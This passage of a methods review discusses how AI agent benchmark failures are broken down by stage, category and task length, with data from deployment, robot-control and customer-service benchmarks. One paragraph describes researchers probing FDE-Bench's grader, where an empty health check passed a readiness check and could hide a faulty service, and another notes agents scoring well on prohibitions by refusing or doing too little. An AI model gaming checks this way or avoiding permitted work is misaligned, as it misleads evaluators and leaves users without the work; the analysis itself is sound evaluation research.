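It also leaves out the strongest system tested, GPT-5.6-Sol in the Codex harness, which met every requirement on 37 of the benchmark's 126 tasks. Only 25 of the 126 are prediction tasks, so at least 12 of its successes came from the group where the other ten agents had none. In that group, its episode hazard is at most about 88%, and it must have passed the analysis stage at least 12 times.

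### Software deployment

In FDE-Bench, agents write the configuration that turns application code into a running service. Ding and colleagues predicted that the most common failure would be software that builds but does not run. They reasoned that configuration files are static text with many public examples, whereas starting a service and keeping it running requires an agent to respond to a live system. Each of the seven models attempted each task once, in the same harness.

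| Stage | Runs reaching it | Runs failing there | Share of all 313 failures | Hazard | Failures that ended at a step or time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 952 | 52 | 17% | 5.5% | 22 |
| Readiness | 900 | 110 | 35% | 12.2% | 43 |
| Behaviour | 790 | 97 | 31% | 12.3% | 33 |
| Conformance | 693 | 54 | 17% | 7.8% | 5 |

The prediction was right about the largest group of failures, the 110 at readiness, where the service has to start and stay up. But only about one in eight of the runs that built successfully failed at readiness, which is practically the same hazard as at behaviour, the next stage. Readiness has more failures than behaviour mainly because more runs reached it.

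The last two rows depend on how Ding and colleagues count failures. Behaviour and conformance are checked in parallel, but a run that failed both counts only as a behaviour failure.

The published average scores show how much the order of the two checks matters, because a run that fails both scores lower than a run that fails only one. The averages imply that 19 of the 97 runs counted as behaviour failures also failed conformance. If conformance came first, the table would show 73 conformance failures (a hazard of 9.2%) and 78 behaviour failures (10.9%), and readiness would have the highest hazard of the four stages.

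When checks run in parallel, dividing each check's failures by the same number of runs is clearer, and the resulting rates don't depend on the order of the checks. Of the 790 runs that were ready, 12.3% failed behaviour, 9.2% failed conformance and 2.4% failed both.

The pooled table also hides differences between models. Readiness is the most common problem overall, but Claude Sonnet 5 failed most often at conformance and DeepSeek-V4-Flash at behaviour, so the pooled result would mislead a developer working with either one. The evidence for each model is thin, since Claude Sonnet 5 has only 37 failures across four stages and DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 46. One of Claude Sonnet 5's failures, at the build stage, involved a defect in the task, whose instructions left out a step that the grader performs.

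Of the 226 runs that ended at a step or time limit, 123 (54%) still passed, a far higher rate than for timed-out runs on Terminal-Bench. The grader tests whatever files the agent has left, and an agent that finishes its work but keeps testing it can reach the limit with a correct solution in place.

Limits ended 39% of the runs that failed at readiness but 9% of those that failed at conformance, the last stage. Agents submitted the other 49 conformance failures themselves, so they apparently decided the work was done. This is plausible because conformance covers requirements such as the size of the software package and the permissions it runs with. A service that breaks one of these rules can still respond normally, so the agent may see no sign of a problem.

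If a checkpoint is too easy to pass, failures can also show up at a later stage. Ding and colleagues tried several ways of cheating the grader. None of these submissions passed all four checks, but one with an empty health check passed readiness. If an agent hid a faulty service behind such a health check, its failure would appear in the table under behaviour or conformance.

### Robot control

*Embodied First Exam* tests coding agents that control simulated robots. An agent can send movements directly, write a program that controls the robot, or train a policy to do so. The main results cover eight agents, which each attempted 456 hard tasks once in each setting. In the Standard Setting, the agent sees only the robot's sensor data and normally cannot start again. The best agent in this setting, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, solved 34% of the tasks.

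The researchers split 427 of the tasks into stages, averaging 5.6 per task. Each stage is a change in the world. For example, if the robot has to put a tomato into a closed fridge, it completes the first stage once the door is open, the second once the tomato is inside, and the third once the door is shut. A graph gives the order in which the stages must be completed.

The failure stage here is normally the stage where something irreversible happened, such as the robot falling over. If nothing irreversible happened, it is the unmet stage with the earliest mistake that the agent did not correct. It can therefore differ from the first failed stage in the usual sense. For example, a robot that drops the tomato before opening the fridge fails at "the tomato is inside", even though the fridge is still shut. Other agents assigned these labels. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote most of them, and Claude Sonnet 5.5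 wrote the rest and reviewed them all, so the results depend on how accurately two models read videos and logs. The eight agents failed 5,272 labelled attempts, of which the analysis excludes 500, mostly because the agent never submitted an answer or a content filter ended its session.

The main finding is that different agents tend to fail a task at the same stage. For each task, the researchers compared every pair of agents that failed it and computed the share of pairs that failed at the same stage. For example, if seven of eight agents fail at one stage and the eighth fails at another, 21 of the 28 pairs match, or 75%. In the Standard Setting, the share averaged 61% across tasks.

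Some agreement is inevitable because agents tend to fail early. A baseline of random failures weighted toward early stages gave 37% agreement, and one using each stage type's usual failure rate gave 48%. The observed agreement is well above both.

The first stage accounts for 62% of the failures of the five weaker agents but 41% of those of the three strongest, so the researchers repeated the comparison with only the three strongest. Those agents agreed 56% of the time, compared with 31% for random failures. Agreement at later stages made up 28 of the 56 points, compared with 13 of the 31 in the random baseline, so failures at the first stage don't fully explain the clustering.

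Clustering shows that some stages of a task are harder than others for most agents, but not that the agents fail for the same reason. In one task, the robot has to catch a ball in a cup twice. Seven of the eight agents made the first catch but missed the second, in three different ways. The clustering also depends on how finely the labelling agent divided each task, because a broad stage that contains most of the work will also contain most of the failures.

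In the Standard Setting, only 33% of the attempts that got past the stage where the other agents most often failed went on to complete the task.

Hazards also differ by kind of stage. Stages that change a material, such as wiping or pouring, have the highest hazard, at 66%. Stages that move the robot's own body, such as walking, come next at 45%, while stages that operate a mechanism, such as a door, have a hazard of 20%. Material stages still account for only 14% of failures. Stages that place or fit one object relative to another account for 38%, because the benchmark has many more of them.

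Failure rates vary a lot within the broad categories. Among mechanism stages, opening a door or lid fails 38% of the time, closing one 19% and pressing a button 3%. Each category also occurs mostly in particular groups of tasks and with particular robots. For instance, every failure in the painting tasks occurs at a material stage. A high hazard for material stages might therefore reflect how hard those tasks are in general.

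An agent can also have a high share of one kind of failure without a high hazard for it. GPT-6 Astra dropped or lost its grip on an object in 17% of its failures, the highest share of the eight agents. But it also reached more stages that require a grip, and it lost hold in 5.6% of them, against 7.5% for the other agents combined. That difference could be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that GPT-6 Astra grips better or worse than the others. The agents differed more clearly in how often they failed to make contact at all. The five weaker agents failed in this way at 9.1% to 18.5% of the contact stages they reached, and the three strongest at 2.7% to 3.7%.

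### Resets and perfect information

*Embodied First Exam* also has a Privileged Setting, in which the agent can read the exact position of every object and reset the simulation as often as it likes. Of the 391 tasks available in both settings, GPT-6 Astra solved 77% in the Privileged Setting and 30% in the Standard Setting. The hardest stage of a task is often the same in both settings. After excluding tasks where the first stage was the most common failure stage in both settings, 83 tasks had a single most common failure stage in each setting. That stage was the same in both for 57% of them, compared with 9% expected from random failures.

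GPT-6 Astra solved 28% of the same 391 tasks with neither privilege, in a baseline that runs some of them in real time. Exact object positions alone raised this to 45%, unlimited resets with the ability to save and restore the simulation raised it to 53%, and both together raised it to 68%. With resets alone, two thirds of the successes came in an episode that started from a saved state. The agent could save its progress just before a difficult stage and retry that stage without repeating the whole task.

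A stage hazard mostly measures failure on one chance at the stage if the agent can't reset, but with unlimited resets it measures failure after as many tries as the time limit allows.

The researchers compared stages that need precision, such as fitting parts together, with coarse stages, such as putting an object in a container. In the Privileged Setting, both kinds had a hazard of 22%. In the Standard Setting, the hazard rose to 56% for precise stages and 38% for coarse ones. In one example, Claude Opus 5.5 held the front guard of a fan at least 36 degrees out of alignment, but the fitting allows at most 5.

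Different runs reach each stage in the two settings, so part of that difference may come from selection. Among only the cases where the same agent reached the same stage in both settings, the hazard rose by 25 percentage points at precise stages and 15 at coarse ones. The gap between the two kinds of stage shrank from 18 points to 10 but remained statistically significant.

Finally, they gave GPT-6 Astra each privilege on the Standard tests it had failed and counted how many it then solved. Some failures would turn into successes on a second attempt even without a privilege. They roughly estimated how many from a run that added no privileges and only hid the success signal from the agent.

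| Conditions of the new attempt | Solved, of 91 failures at precise stages | Solved, of 97 failures at coarse stages |
|---|---|---|
| No privileges, success signal hidden | 19% | 14% |
| Exact object positions | 21% | 34% |
| Unlimited resets and saved states | 36% | 44% |
| Both | 47% | 67% |
| Privileged Setting | 73% | 60% |

Exact positions helped at coarse stages but made almost no difference at precise ones. A robot that knows where a bolt is may still fail to screw it in, though a chance to retry does help. A hazard profile identifies the stages where agents fail, but the researchers had to change the conditions to learn what would help. These results come from one agent, and the precise and coarse failures come from different groups of tasks, so the table is better evidence about each kind of stage than about the difference between them.

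### Comparing the benchmarks

The three profiles differ. In ClinLens, most runs failed at a single stage. In FDE-Bench, fewer than one in eight of the runs that reached any given stage failed there. In *Embodied First Exam*, agents failed most often at the first stage. Some of this difference comes from how the tasks were chosen. Zhu and colleagues selected difficult workflows, and the robot researchers removed tasks that a weaker screening agent had solved, except for some that a task group's designers asked to keep. By contrast, the best model in FDE-Bench solved 75% of tasks. Hazard levels therefore can't be compared across the benchmarks.

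The benchmarks also differ in what they can measure after a failure. In FDE-Bench, software that does not build cannot be tested for its behaviour, so any later faults are unknown. ClinLens can check a finished submission for several faults at once, which revealed its overlapping failures. In FeatureArc, the benchmark of successive software requests, agents continue after a failed stage and sometimes recover. A profile that ends at the first failure would leave this out.

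All of these studies use a rule to assign a run with more than one fault to a stage. ClinLens follows the evaluator's order, FDE-Bench uses a reporting priority, and most of the robot labels are based on the earliest uncorrected mistake. A different rule would give a different breakdown of the same runs.

*Embodied First Exam* tested whether its ranking of stage types by hazard carries over to new tasks. It ranked the types on all but one group of robot tasks, then checked each pair of types in the remaining group. The ranking held for 55% of 313 pairs, when guessing would give about 50%. The agent's identity predicted failure at a stage better than the type of stage did. These comparisons used the same agents and labelling procedure throughout, so a ranking of stages from hospital records or software deployment would probably be an even poorer guide to a new kind of task.

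## What does splitting a score by task category or system component show?

A breakdown by category avoids the selection problem that affects stage hazards, because agents attempt every case in a category regardless of how they did on the others. Tests of a single component, such as an agent's memory or its price check, avoid it too. Both can reveal a fault that barely changes the total score. Evaluators must also decide how much each category or component counts, and that decision can change which agent ranks higher.

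### The total is a weighted mean

Suppose slice i holds a share wᵢ of the cases and the agent passes a share rᵢ of them. If every case belongs to exactly one slice, the aggregate score is

A = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

When only one slice changes, the aggregate moves by that slice's share times its own change:

ΔA = wᵢ × Δrᵢ

A slice with 5% of the cases can move the total score by at most 5 points, even if its pass rate drops from 100% to zero. A large drop in one slice that barely changes the total is called masking.

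The total score can also change while the score in every category stays the same, if the mix of cases changes. An agent that passes 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones scores 70% when half the cases are easy and 82% when four fifths are.

### Breaking components on purpose

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, measured masking in a working product that takes food and drink orders. Much of the agent is ordinary software around the language model. One part matches the customer's words to catalogue entries, another rejects out-of-scope requests, and another recalculates prices.

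The researchers wrote tests for each part and grouped them into 23 slices. Of the 238 cases, 225 test one component each and 13 are older end-to-end cases. A component test supplies an input and compares the output with the exact expected answer. For example, one test gives the pricing code a cart and a price list and checks the total. None of the component tests calls a language model, so all 225 finish in 2.39 seconds, while one live conversation with the agent takes a median of 73 seconds. The tests run on every proposed code change, and a drop in any slice's pass rate blocks it.

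All 238 cases passed at the start. Zhang and colleagues then broke seven components, one at a time, and reran the tests. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Component and fault | Cases in its slice | Failures in its slice | Failures in all 238 cases | Fall in the aggregate | Slices affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation rules never escalate | 16 | 8 (50.0%) | 11 | 4.6 points | 2 |
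| Intent detector returns nothing | 20 | 5 (25.0%) | 10 | 4.2 points | 2 |
| Security scan allows everything | 19 | 12 (63.2%) | 12 | 5.0 points | 1 |
| Out-of-scope filter never rejects | 11 | 4 (36.4%) | 4 | 1.7 points | 1 |
| Rewriter leaves text unchanged | 15 | 12 (80.0%) | 14 | 5.9 points | 3 |
| Request splitter finds no sub-goals | 11 | 10 (90.9%) | 14 | 5.9 points | 2 |
| Catalogue matcher returns nothing | 21 | 20 (95.2%) | 63 | 26.5 points | 9 |

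The out-of-scope filter is the clearest case of masking. Its fault caused four failures, which are 36.4% of the 11 cases in its slice but only 1.7% of all 238 cases, because the slice makes up just 4.6% of the total.

Each of the first six faults mostly affected its own slice, which moved by 25 to 91 points while the aggregate moved by 1.7 to 5.9. The seventh spread to nine slices, because many other components depend on knowing which catalogue entry the customer means. It caused 20 failures in its own slice and 43 elsewhere, and the slice that checks for allergens failed completely. The number of slices that fall therefore suggests whether a fault is local or in something the slices share.

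In five of the seven experiments, the broken component's slice had the largest drop in score, and in the other two it had the second largest. In one of those two, the intent detector was broken, but the slice for answering common questions dropped most, losing five of its six cases, so a developer who looked only at the worst slice would have started with the wrong component.

An early version of the experiment also produced false signals. The researchers reused one running copy of the software for several test passes, so an order placed in one pass was still there in the next and made unrelated tests fail. They noticed the problem when slice scores changed with no fault present, and afterwards they started each pass with a fresh copy.

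Zhang and colleagues trace their approach to *CheckList*, a method for testing language software that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. *CheckList* replaced a single accuracy figure with a grid of results, sorted by capability and kind of test. Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent's internal parts.

### Slices without tests

Four of the 23 slices had no test cases. Zhang and colleagues give such slices no score and list them as uncovered on every run, whereas many dashboards would leave them out of the average or show them as passing. An untested slice has zero weight in the aggregate, so the component could fail completely without changing the total.

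After an earlier batch of fixes to the product, the agent failed to place the order in about half of the conversations where a customer had explicitly confirmed it. A language model was judging live conversations, but its aggregate score barely moved, and people found the problem by reading the conversations. The component tests would also have missed it, because the behaviour belongs to one of the four uncovered slices, but the list of those slices would have shown that it was untested.

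### How far the fault experiment goes

Part of the result follows from the design, because the researchers wrote each slice to detect faults in its own component. They acknowledge this and argue that the real findings are that the aggregate score changed little and most other slices stayed stable. They also chose the faults themselves, and most of these disable a component completely. When they recreated two real faults from the product's history, neither changed any slice's score, because no test covered the affected behaviour. So there is still no evidence that these slices locate faults nobody planned for.

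The tests also cover only the parts of the agent that work without a language model, so they cannot detect when a model misunderstands a customer or writes a misleading reply. The baseline is whatever the software did when the researchers recorded it, so a passing slice shows that the behaviour has not changed since then, but that behaviour may still be wrong.

The amount of masking depends on the test set. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 16 new cases for a Starbucks menu in Singapore, spread over the same seven components. Every matching slice fell by 50 to 100 points, but this time the aggregate fell by 6 to 38 points. The larger aggregate drop follows from the identity, since each slice held a much larger share of the cases.

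Masking isn't really a problem in a suite like this one, either, because the tests give the same result every time and the baseline is 100%. Even four new failures are obvious from the total, and the log lists them. Masking becomes a problem when scores vary by chance. If the 238 cases were live runs of an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the difference between two evaluations of the unchanged agent would have a standard error of about 3.7 points, more than twice the fall of 1.7 points. For a slice of 11 runs, the standard error would be about 17 points, so a fall of 36 points would be roughly twice the standard error. In general, if a slice contains a fraction w of the cases, a fault confined to it causes a fall that is 1/√w times larger relative to the standard error in the slice than in the total. Here that is nearly five times, although checking many small slices also produces false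 alarms.

### Weights can change the ranking

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 agents on 555 customer-relations tasks in nine business domains. An agent might have to issue a refund or move an appointment by calling the right tools in a simulated business database. The main score, strict accuracy, is the share of tasks on which an agent passes every check the task designers specified.

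Claude Opus 5 solved 459 tasks (82.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 455 (82.0%), so Opus 5 ranks higher on strict accuracy. The order reverses if each domain counts equally, with Sonnet 4.6 at 87.2% and Opus 5 at 86.7%.

Most of the reversal comes from two domains. Opus 5 solved six more of the 95 retail tasks but two fewer of the 23 field service tasks, and its gains and losses in the other seven domains cancel out. In strict accuracy, that is a net gain of four tasks. In the domain average, the retail gain adds 0.70 points and the field service loss subtracts 0.97, because field service has fewer tasks, so each one counts for more.

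Strict accuracy weights each domain by its number of tasks, so customer support counts for 23% of the score and sales for 3%. The domain average gives each 11%. Neither weighting is correct in itself, and a company choosing an agent would do better to weight domains by its own workload. Gemini 3.8 Flash leads overall with 83.6%, and Muse Glimmer 30B is twelfth with 78.7%, but Muse Glimmer has the best customer support score, 68.0% against Gemini's 63.2%. If the other domains keep their relative proportions, Muse Glimmer would overtake Gemini once customer support made up more than about 62% of the work. That figure is rough because the gap in customer support is only six tasks in a single round of runs.

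Sometimes the weights make little difference. *FinTrace* (2026) scores 13 models on nine measures of how well they use financial tools. Dropping any one measure, rebalancing the groups of measures or taking the median barely changed the ranking and never changed the top three. No choice of weights can reverse the order of two agents if one is better in every slice, but weights matter when the agents have different strengths and similar totals.

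The choice of categories can matter as much as the weights. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of problems that combine several mental skills, assigns each problem to one main category. Nearly every model does well on "constraints", the category for problems about following stated restrictions. Models may be good at these problems. The paper considers it at least as plausible that harder problems involving constraints also need mathematics or logic, and so were assigned to other categories.

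Banerjee and colleagues allow a task to have several capability tags, so their 555 tasks have 767 tags in total. This avoids forcing a mixed task into one category, but the categories overlap, so their scores no longer average to the overall score. For the overall comparison, they use non-overlapping domains.

### Component scores with different denominators

Banerjee and colleagues also break results down by type of check. A task may require certain tool calls, arguments, call order, reply content or final database state. It may also forbid some actions or protect some records from change. Each task includes only the checks that apply to it, so the number of tasks behind each score varies widely. Checks on required actions apply to 529 tasks, reply content to 402, final state to 180 and protected records to 45.

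This makes the pass rates hard to compare. Across the 16 agents, action checks pass on 70% to 90% of the tasks that have them, and final-state checks on 74% to 97%. The final-state rates may be higher because the 180 tasks with those checks are easier, rather than because agents are better at leaving the database in the right state than at taking the right actions.

Even a single component can have two legitimate scores, depending on which tasks are counted. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 371 of the 402 reply checks, or 92.3%. In another analysis, Banerjee and colleagues keep all 555 tasks and count the 153 without a reply check as passes, which gives 94.4%. The second score makes sense as the first step in a sequence of checks, but as a measure of reply quality it gives credit for replies that were never checked.

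That sequence starts with the tasks that pass on the reply alone and adds the other checks one by one. It is the fairer comparison because every step uses the same tasks. For the four agents shown, judging only the reply overstates strict accuracy by 10.5 to 11.0 points. The difference is mostly cases where the agent wrote a suitable answer but did not do the work properly. Adding the action check removes 45 to 50 tasks, but because it comes right after the reply check, that count includes failures that later checks would also have caught.

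An agent can also score well on one component because it does too little. On the 165 tasks that forbid something, agents respected the prohibitions in 91.2% of runs but passed every check in only 66.8%. Nemotron Super 3 120B had the best record on prohibitions, 95.2%, but ranked fourteenth overall and made the fewest tool calls per task. Banerjee and colleagues point out that an agent may avoid a forbidden action because it refused, never had access to the tool, or failed to act at all. The prohibition score alone doesn't separate these cases, so anyone choosing a cautious agent also needs to look at the completion rate.

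### Interface components

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses separate short tasks for each component. It tests agents that operate web pages, and the components are page controls such as date pickers, sliders and menus. The benchmark has 2,910 tasks covering 97 types of control in 14 families, with about 30 per type. A program checks the final state of the control.

The researchers gave agents the same tasks in four different ways. Three share a harness and allow one action per step: a screenshot with a text outline of the page (the accessibility tree), a screenshot with numbered labels on the controls, and a plain screenshot on which the agent clicks by coordinates. The fourth is Browser-Use, a separate framework with access to the page's code and up to four actions per step. These are average pass rates for six models:

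| Family of controls | Average | Plain screenshot | Numbered labels | Accessibility tree | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drag and drop, workspace | 47.7% | 57.4% | 31.8% | 72.1% | 29.7% |
| Sliders and other precise settings | 59.4% | 56.2% | 53.9% | 53.8% | 74.0% |
| Advanced editors | 61.9% | 46.4% | 49.7% | 67.8% | 83.6% |
| Date and time | 71.2% | 59.4% | 65.8% | 76.2% | 83.4% |
| Commands and navigation | 91.6% | 83.1% | 89.9% | 96.1% | 97.3% |

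The models complete 72% of drag-and-drop tasks with the accessibility tree but only 30% with Browser-Use, which is the best setting for advanced editors. This difference is lost in the average column, where drag and drop looks like the hardest family for these agents. As with overall scores, a low component score reflects the harness as well as the model. A developer who wants better results on drag and drop might gain more from changing the harness than the model.

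Component scores can also reveal unexpected weaknesses. Agents succeeded less than 60% of the time on nine types of control that a person handles in one or two steps. They did worst at resizing a table's columns, succeeding 24.4% of the time. In a mixed workflow, a failure like this would be hard to distinguish from poor planning or a misread instruction.

Guan and colleagues also built a second benchmark of 912 tasks that concentrates on the controls agents find difficult. GPT-5.4 mini, working from plain screenshots, scored 77.1% on the full benchmark and 37.7% on this one. The score is lower both because the second benchmark leaves out easy families and because it uses harder tasks within the families it keeps.

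If a workflow needs five interactions and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole workflow succeeds about 33% of the time, provided the failures are independent. Guan and colleagues use this calculation to explain why components matter, but they have not tested whether component scores predict success on complete workflows. The calculation could underestimate success if agents can notice an error and retry, or avoid a difficult control.

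### The case for a single score

The main argument against breakdowns is that category scores often give nearly the same information. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a common factor behind all of them. Language models show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds one factor that accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. If a model's total score predicts its score in every category, reporting the category scores separately adds little except noise.

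The largest of these datasets comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school and professional subjects. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, analysed 4,272 models on 56 of those subjects. The median correlation between pairs of subjects was 0.92. They also estimated each model's general ability, and ranking the models by it gave almost the same order as ranking them by most individual subjects. College mathematics was the main exception, with a rank correlation of 0.44.

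A single score ranks agents, gives a threshold and uses all the data at once. Fixing it in advance also stops people from picking the categories that favour the agent they prefer.

The practical argument holds, but a rule fixed in advance doesn't have to be an average. Zhang and colleagues block a code change if the score on any slice falls, so their single rule depends on every slice. A company could likewise require a minimum score in customer support and rank the agents that meet it by total score.

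### How much do categories add?

The statistical argument depends heavily on which models are compared. About 98% of the MMLU models are community variants of a fairly small set of base models, mostly old and small by current standards. When a pool includes both very weak and strong models, the weak ones do badly at everything, which is enough to produce high correlations.

CRM-Agent-Bench's published domain scores show the effect. Across all 16 agents, customer support and payments scores have a correlation of 0.83. Among the 13 strongest, the correlation is only 0.09, or 0.43 without Muse Glimmer, which is unusually good at customer support. Thirteen agents are too few for a precise estimate, but the three weakest clearly raise the overall correlation a lot. A buyer choosing among the leading agents would learn little from the 0.83 figure.

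Low correlations can mislead too, because short tests are noisy. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) account for this noise in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*. They tested 29 models on 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in eight subject areas, and then simulated the results expected if the models differed in only one ability. In the simulations, the median rank correlation between two subject areas averaged only 0.68. The actual median was 0.43, lower than in 99.4% of the simulations, so rankings vary between subjects more than a single ability predicts.

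Another test in the same study, however, found little evidence that different subjects require different abilities. If they did, the same models should answer questions on the same subject correctly. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of answers, about the same as the 3.1% average in the simulations with one ability. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the subject scores don't measure clearly separate abilities, though small differences between subjects remain possible.

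The case for one factor also weakens when the benchmarks test different kinds of behaviour. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares 18 models on benchmarks of agent safety, such as resistance to hidden malicious instructions. The median correlation between benchmarks is 0.22, and the paper does not infer a common safety factor. A single "safety score" would depend mostly on how the benchmarks were weighted. *APTBench* (2025) reports that scores on general tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics correlate weakly, and often negatively, with scores on agent benchmarks. Most of the evidence for a strong general factor comes from question-and-answer tests, and these results suggest that the factor may not carry over to agents.

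Even where one factor dominates, categories can matter when comparing models with nearly equal totals. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compares pairs of models whose overall accuracy differs by at most 5 points. In English, the median gap was 1.2 points overall but 4.7 points when the gaps in each subject were averaged, ignoring which model was ahead. Some of that increase is inevitable, because differences in opposite directions cancel in the total and chance adds to the gap in each subject. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, handle chance better by comparing their selected questions with random selections of the same size. Overall rankings barely changed on five benchmarks. The order of nearly tied models was sensitive to the selection, except on one benchmark, where the effect was no larger than with random questions.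 They recommend that anyone who relies on a gap of less than one point show that it persists when the mix of questions changes.

Evaluators can also use the general factor to improve category scores. Xie and colleagues estimate each subject score partly from the model's results in other subjects, and use the data to decide how strongly to pull the scores together. In simulations with 18 domains of 50 to 100 questions each, this gave more accurate scores than estimating each domain separately. Forcing all subjects to share one ranking was too crude for the real MMLU data, where it ranked 271 models more than 1,000 places lower than the method that lets subjects differ.

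A single score loses little information in a broad ranking of models that differ widely in ability. It is a poor basis for choosing between models of similar ability for a specific job, especially if the job resembles one category more than the others.

An overall score is also a poor way to check changes to one agent, even if the general factor is strong. That factor describes how models differ from each other, and a fault in one component of one agent may not follow the same pattern. In ComponentBench, moving GPT-5.4 from the accessibility tree to Browser-Use raised its overall pass rate from 81.5% to 90.4% but lowered its pass rate on drag-and-drop tasks from 70% to 55%.

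## Does the risk of failure rise or fall as a task goes on?

A hazard profile gives the failure rate at each named stage of a task. Researchers have also asked, more generally, whether an agent's risk of failing changes as it gets further into a task, whatever the stages contain. The answer affects predictions about long tasks. If the risk stays constant, an agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks should complete about 41% of four-hour tasks (0.8⁴). It should complete more than that if the risk falls along the way, and less if the risk rises.

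Most of the debate is about data that contain no stages at all.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the method. The current version, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), has 228 software tasks. METR typically gets about four engineers to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, it could not get a valid time this way and used an expert's estimate. Each AI system then attempts the tasks, usually several times each, and METR fits a curve that predicts the system's success from the human time, regardless of how long the AI takes. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. GPT-4's is about 4 minutes.

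The curve has the form

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve.

Each task in the suite has one length, and METR scores only whether the agent completed the whole task. So the curve compares tasks of different lengths and doesn't track an agent's progress through a task.

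### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of METR's results. Suppose an agent has the same small risk λ of failing in each minute of human work. To complete a task of t minutes it has to get through every one of them, so its chance of success is e^(−λt). Setting this to one half gives

T₅₀ = ln 2 / λ

This is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Wherever the agent has got to, its chance of surviving another T₅₀ minutes is one half. For any other success rate p, the horizon is −ln p / λ, and dividing by T₅₀ removes λ:

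Tₚ / T₅₀ = ln p / ln 0.5

If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, an agent's 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) should be about a third of its 50% horizon, a ratio of 0.322. This is because the success rate on a task three times as long as the 80% horizon would be 0.8³, or about 51%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

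The model also predicts that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. It predicts that dividing a task doesn't change the overall risk, so one 60-minute task is as risky as six 10-minute ones together. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any of them fails the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. Humans succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies 6% at 12 hours under a constant hazard, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord thought humans might be better at correcting errors. He also pointed out that the human data pool people of different ability, which could produce the same effect.

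Ord called the evidence suggestive and left the formal comparison of curves to later work. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares exponential and logistic curves on a different set of tasks, Project Euler's mathematical programming problems. The two curves gave similar model rankings and similar horizons, so the paper treats fitted horizons as summaries of a benchmark and makes no claim about what happens inside a run.

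### A hazard that can change

The usual next step in survival analysis is the Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale, and κ, the shape parameter, determines how the hazard changes over time. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. The hazard falls over time if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1.

Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data in January 2026. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports his estimates of κ as 0.6 to 0.9 for state-of-the-art models and about 0.37 for humans. Each time the length doubles, the hazard drops by 24% if κ is 0.6 and by 35% if it is 0.37.

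On 4 February 2026, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably have no constant half-life after all. He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have convinced him since, as he noted, a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

The change matters most for high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours, the 99% horizon is about 3.5 minutes under a constant hazard and about 12 seconds under a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6. But METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord reports that it puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher. He concluded that nobody knows these high-reliability horizons with any confidence. He was also puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a very long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% one. A κ closer to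 the human value would have explained this, but the fitted κ was similar to other models'.

### Mixing easy and hard tasks

Zhao objects that these curves cannot show how the hazard changes within a task, because a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards also produces a falling curve. The effect is well known in the study of human mortality, and Ord had raised it in a footnote to his first paper.

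Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones, and an agent attempts each once. The agent has a 10% chance of failing at each stage of an easy task and a 50% chance of failing at each stage of a hard one.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks: runs reaching the stage | 1,000 | 900 | 810 |
| Hard tasks: runs reaching the stage | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Failures on easy tasks | 100 | 90 | 81 |
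| Failures on hard tasks | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| Pooled hazard | 30% | 24% | 19% |

The pooled hazard falls because runs on hard tasks drop out faster. They make up half of the runs at stage 1 but only 24% at stage 3.

The same thing happens if the stages can't be observed and each task has only one length, as in METR's data. With the same mixture at every length, the agent completes 70% of one-stage tasks, 53% of two-stage tasks and 43% of three-stage tasks. A constant hazard of 30% per stage would give 70%, 49% and 34%. A Weibull curve fitted to the first set of figures would show a falling hazard, even though the hazard doesn't fall within any individual task.

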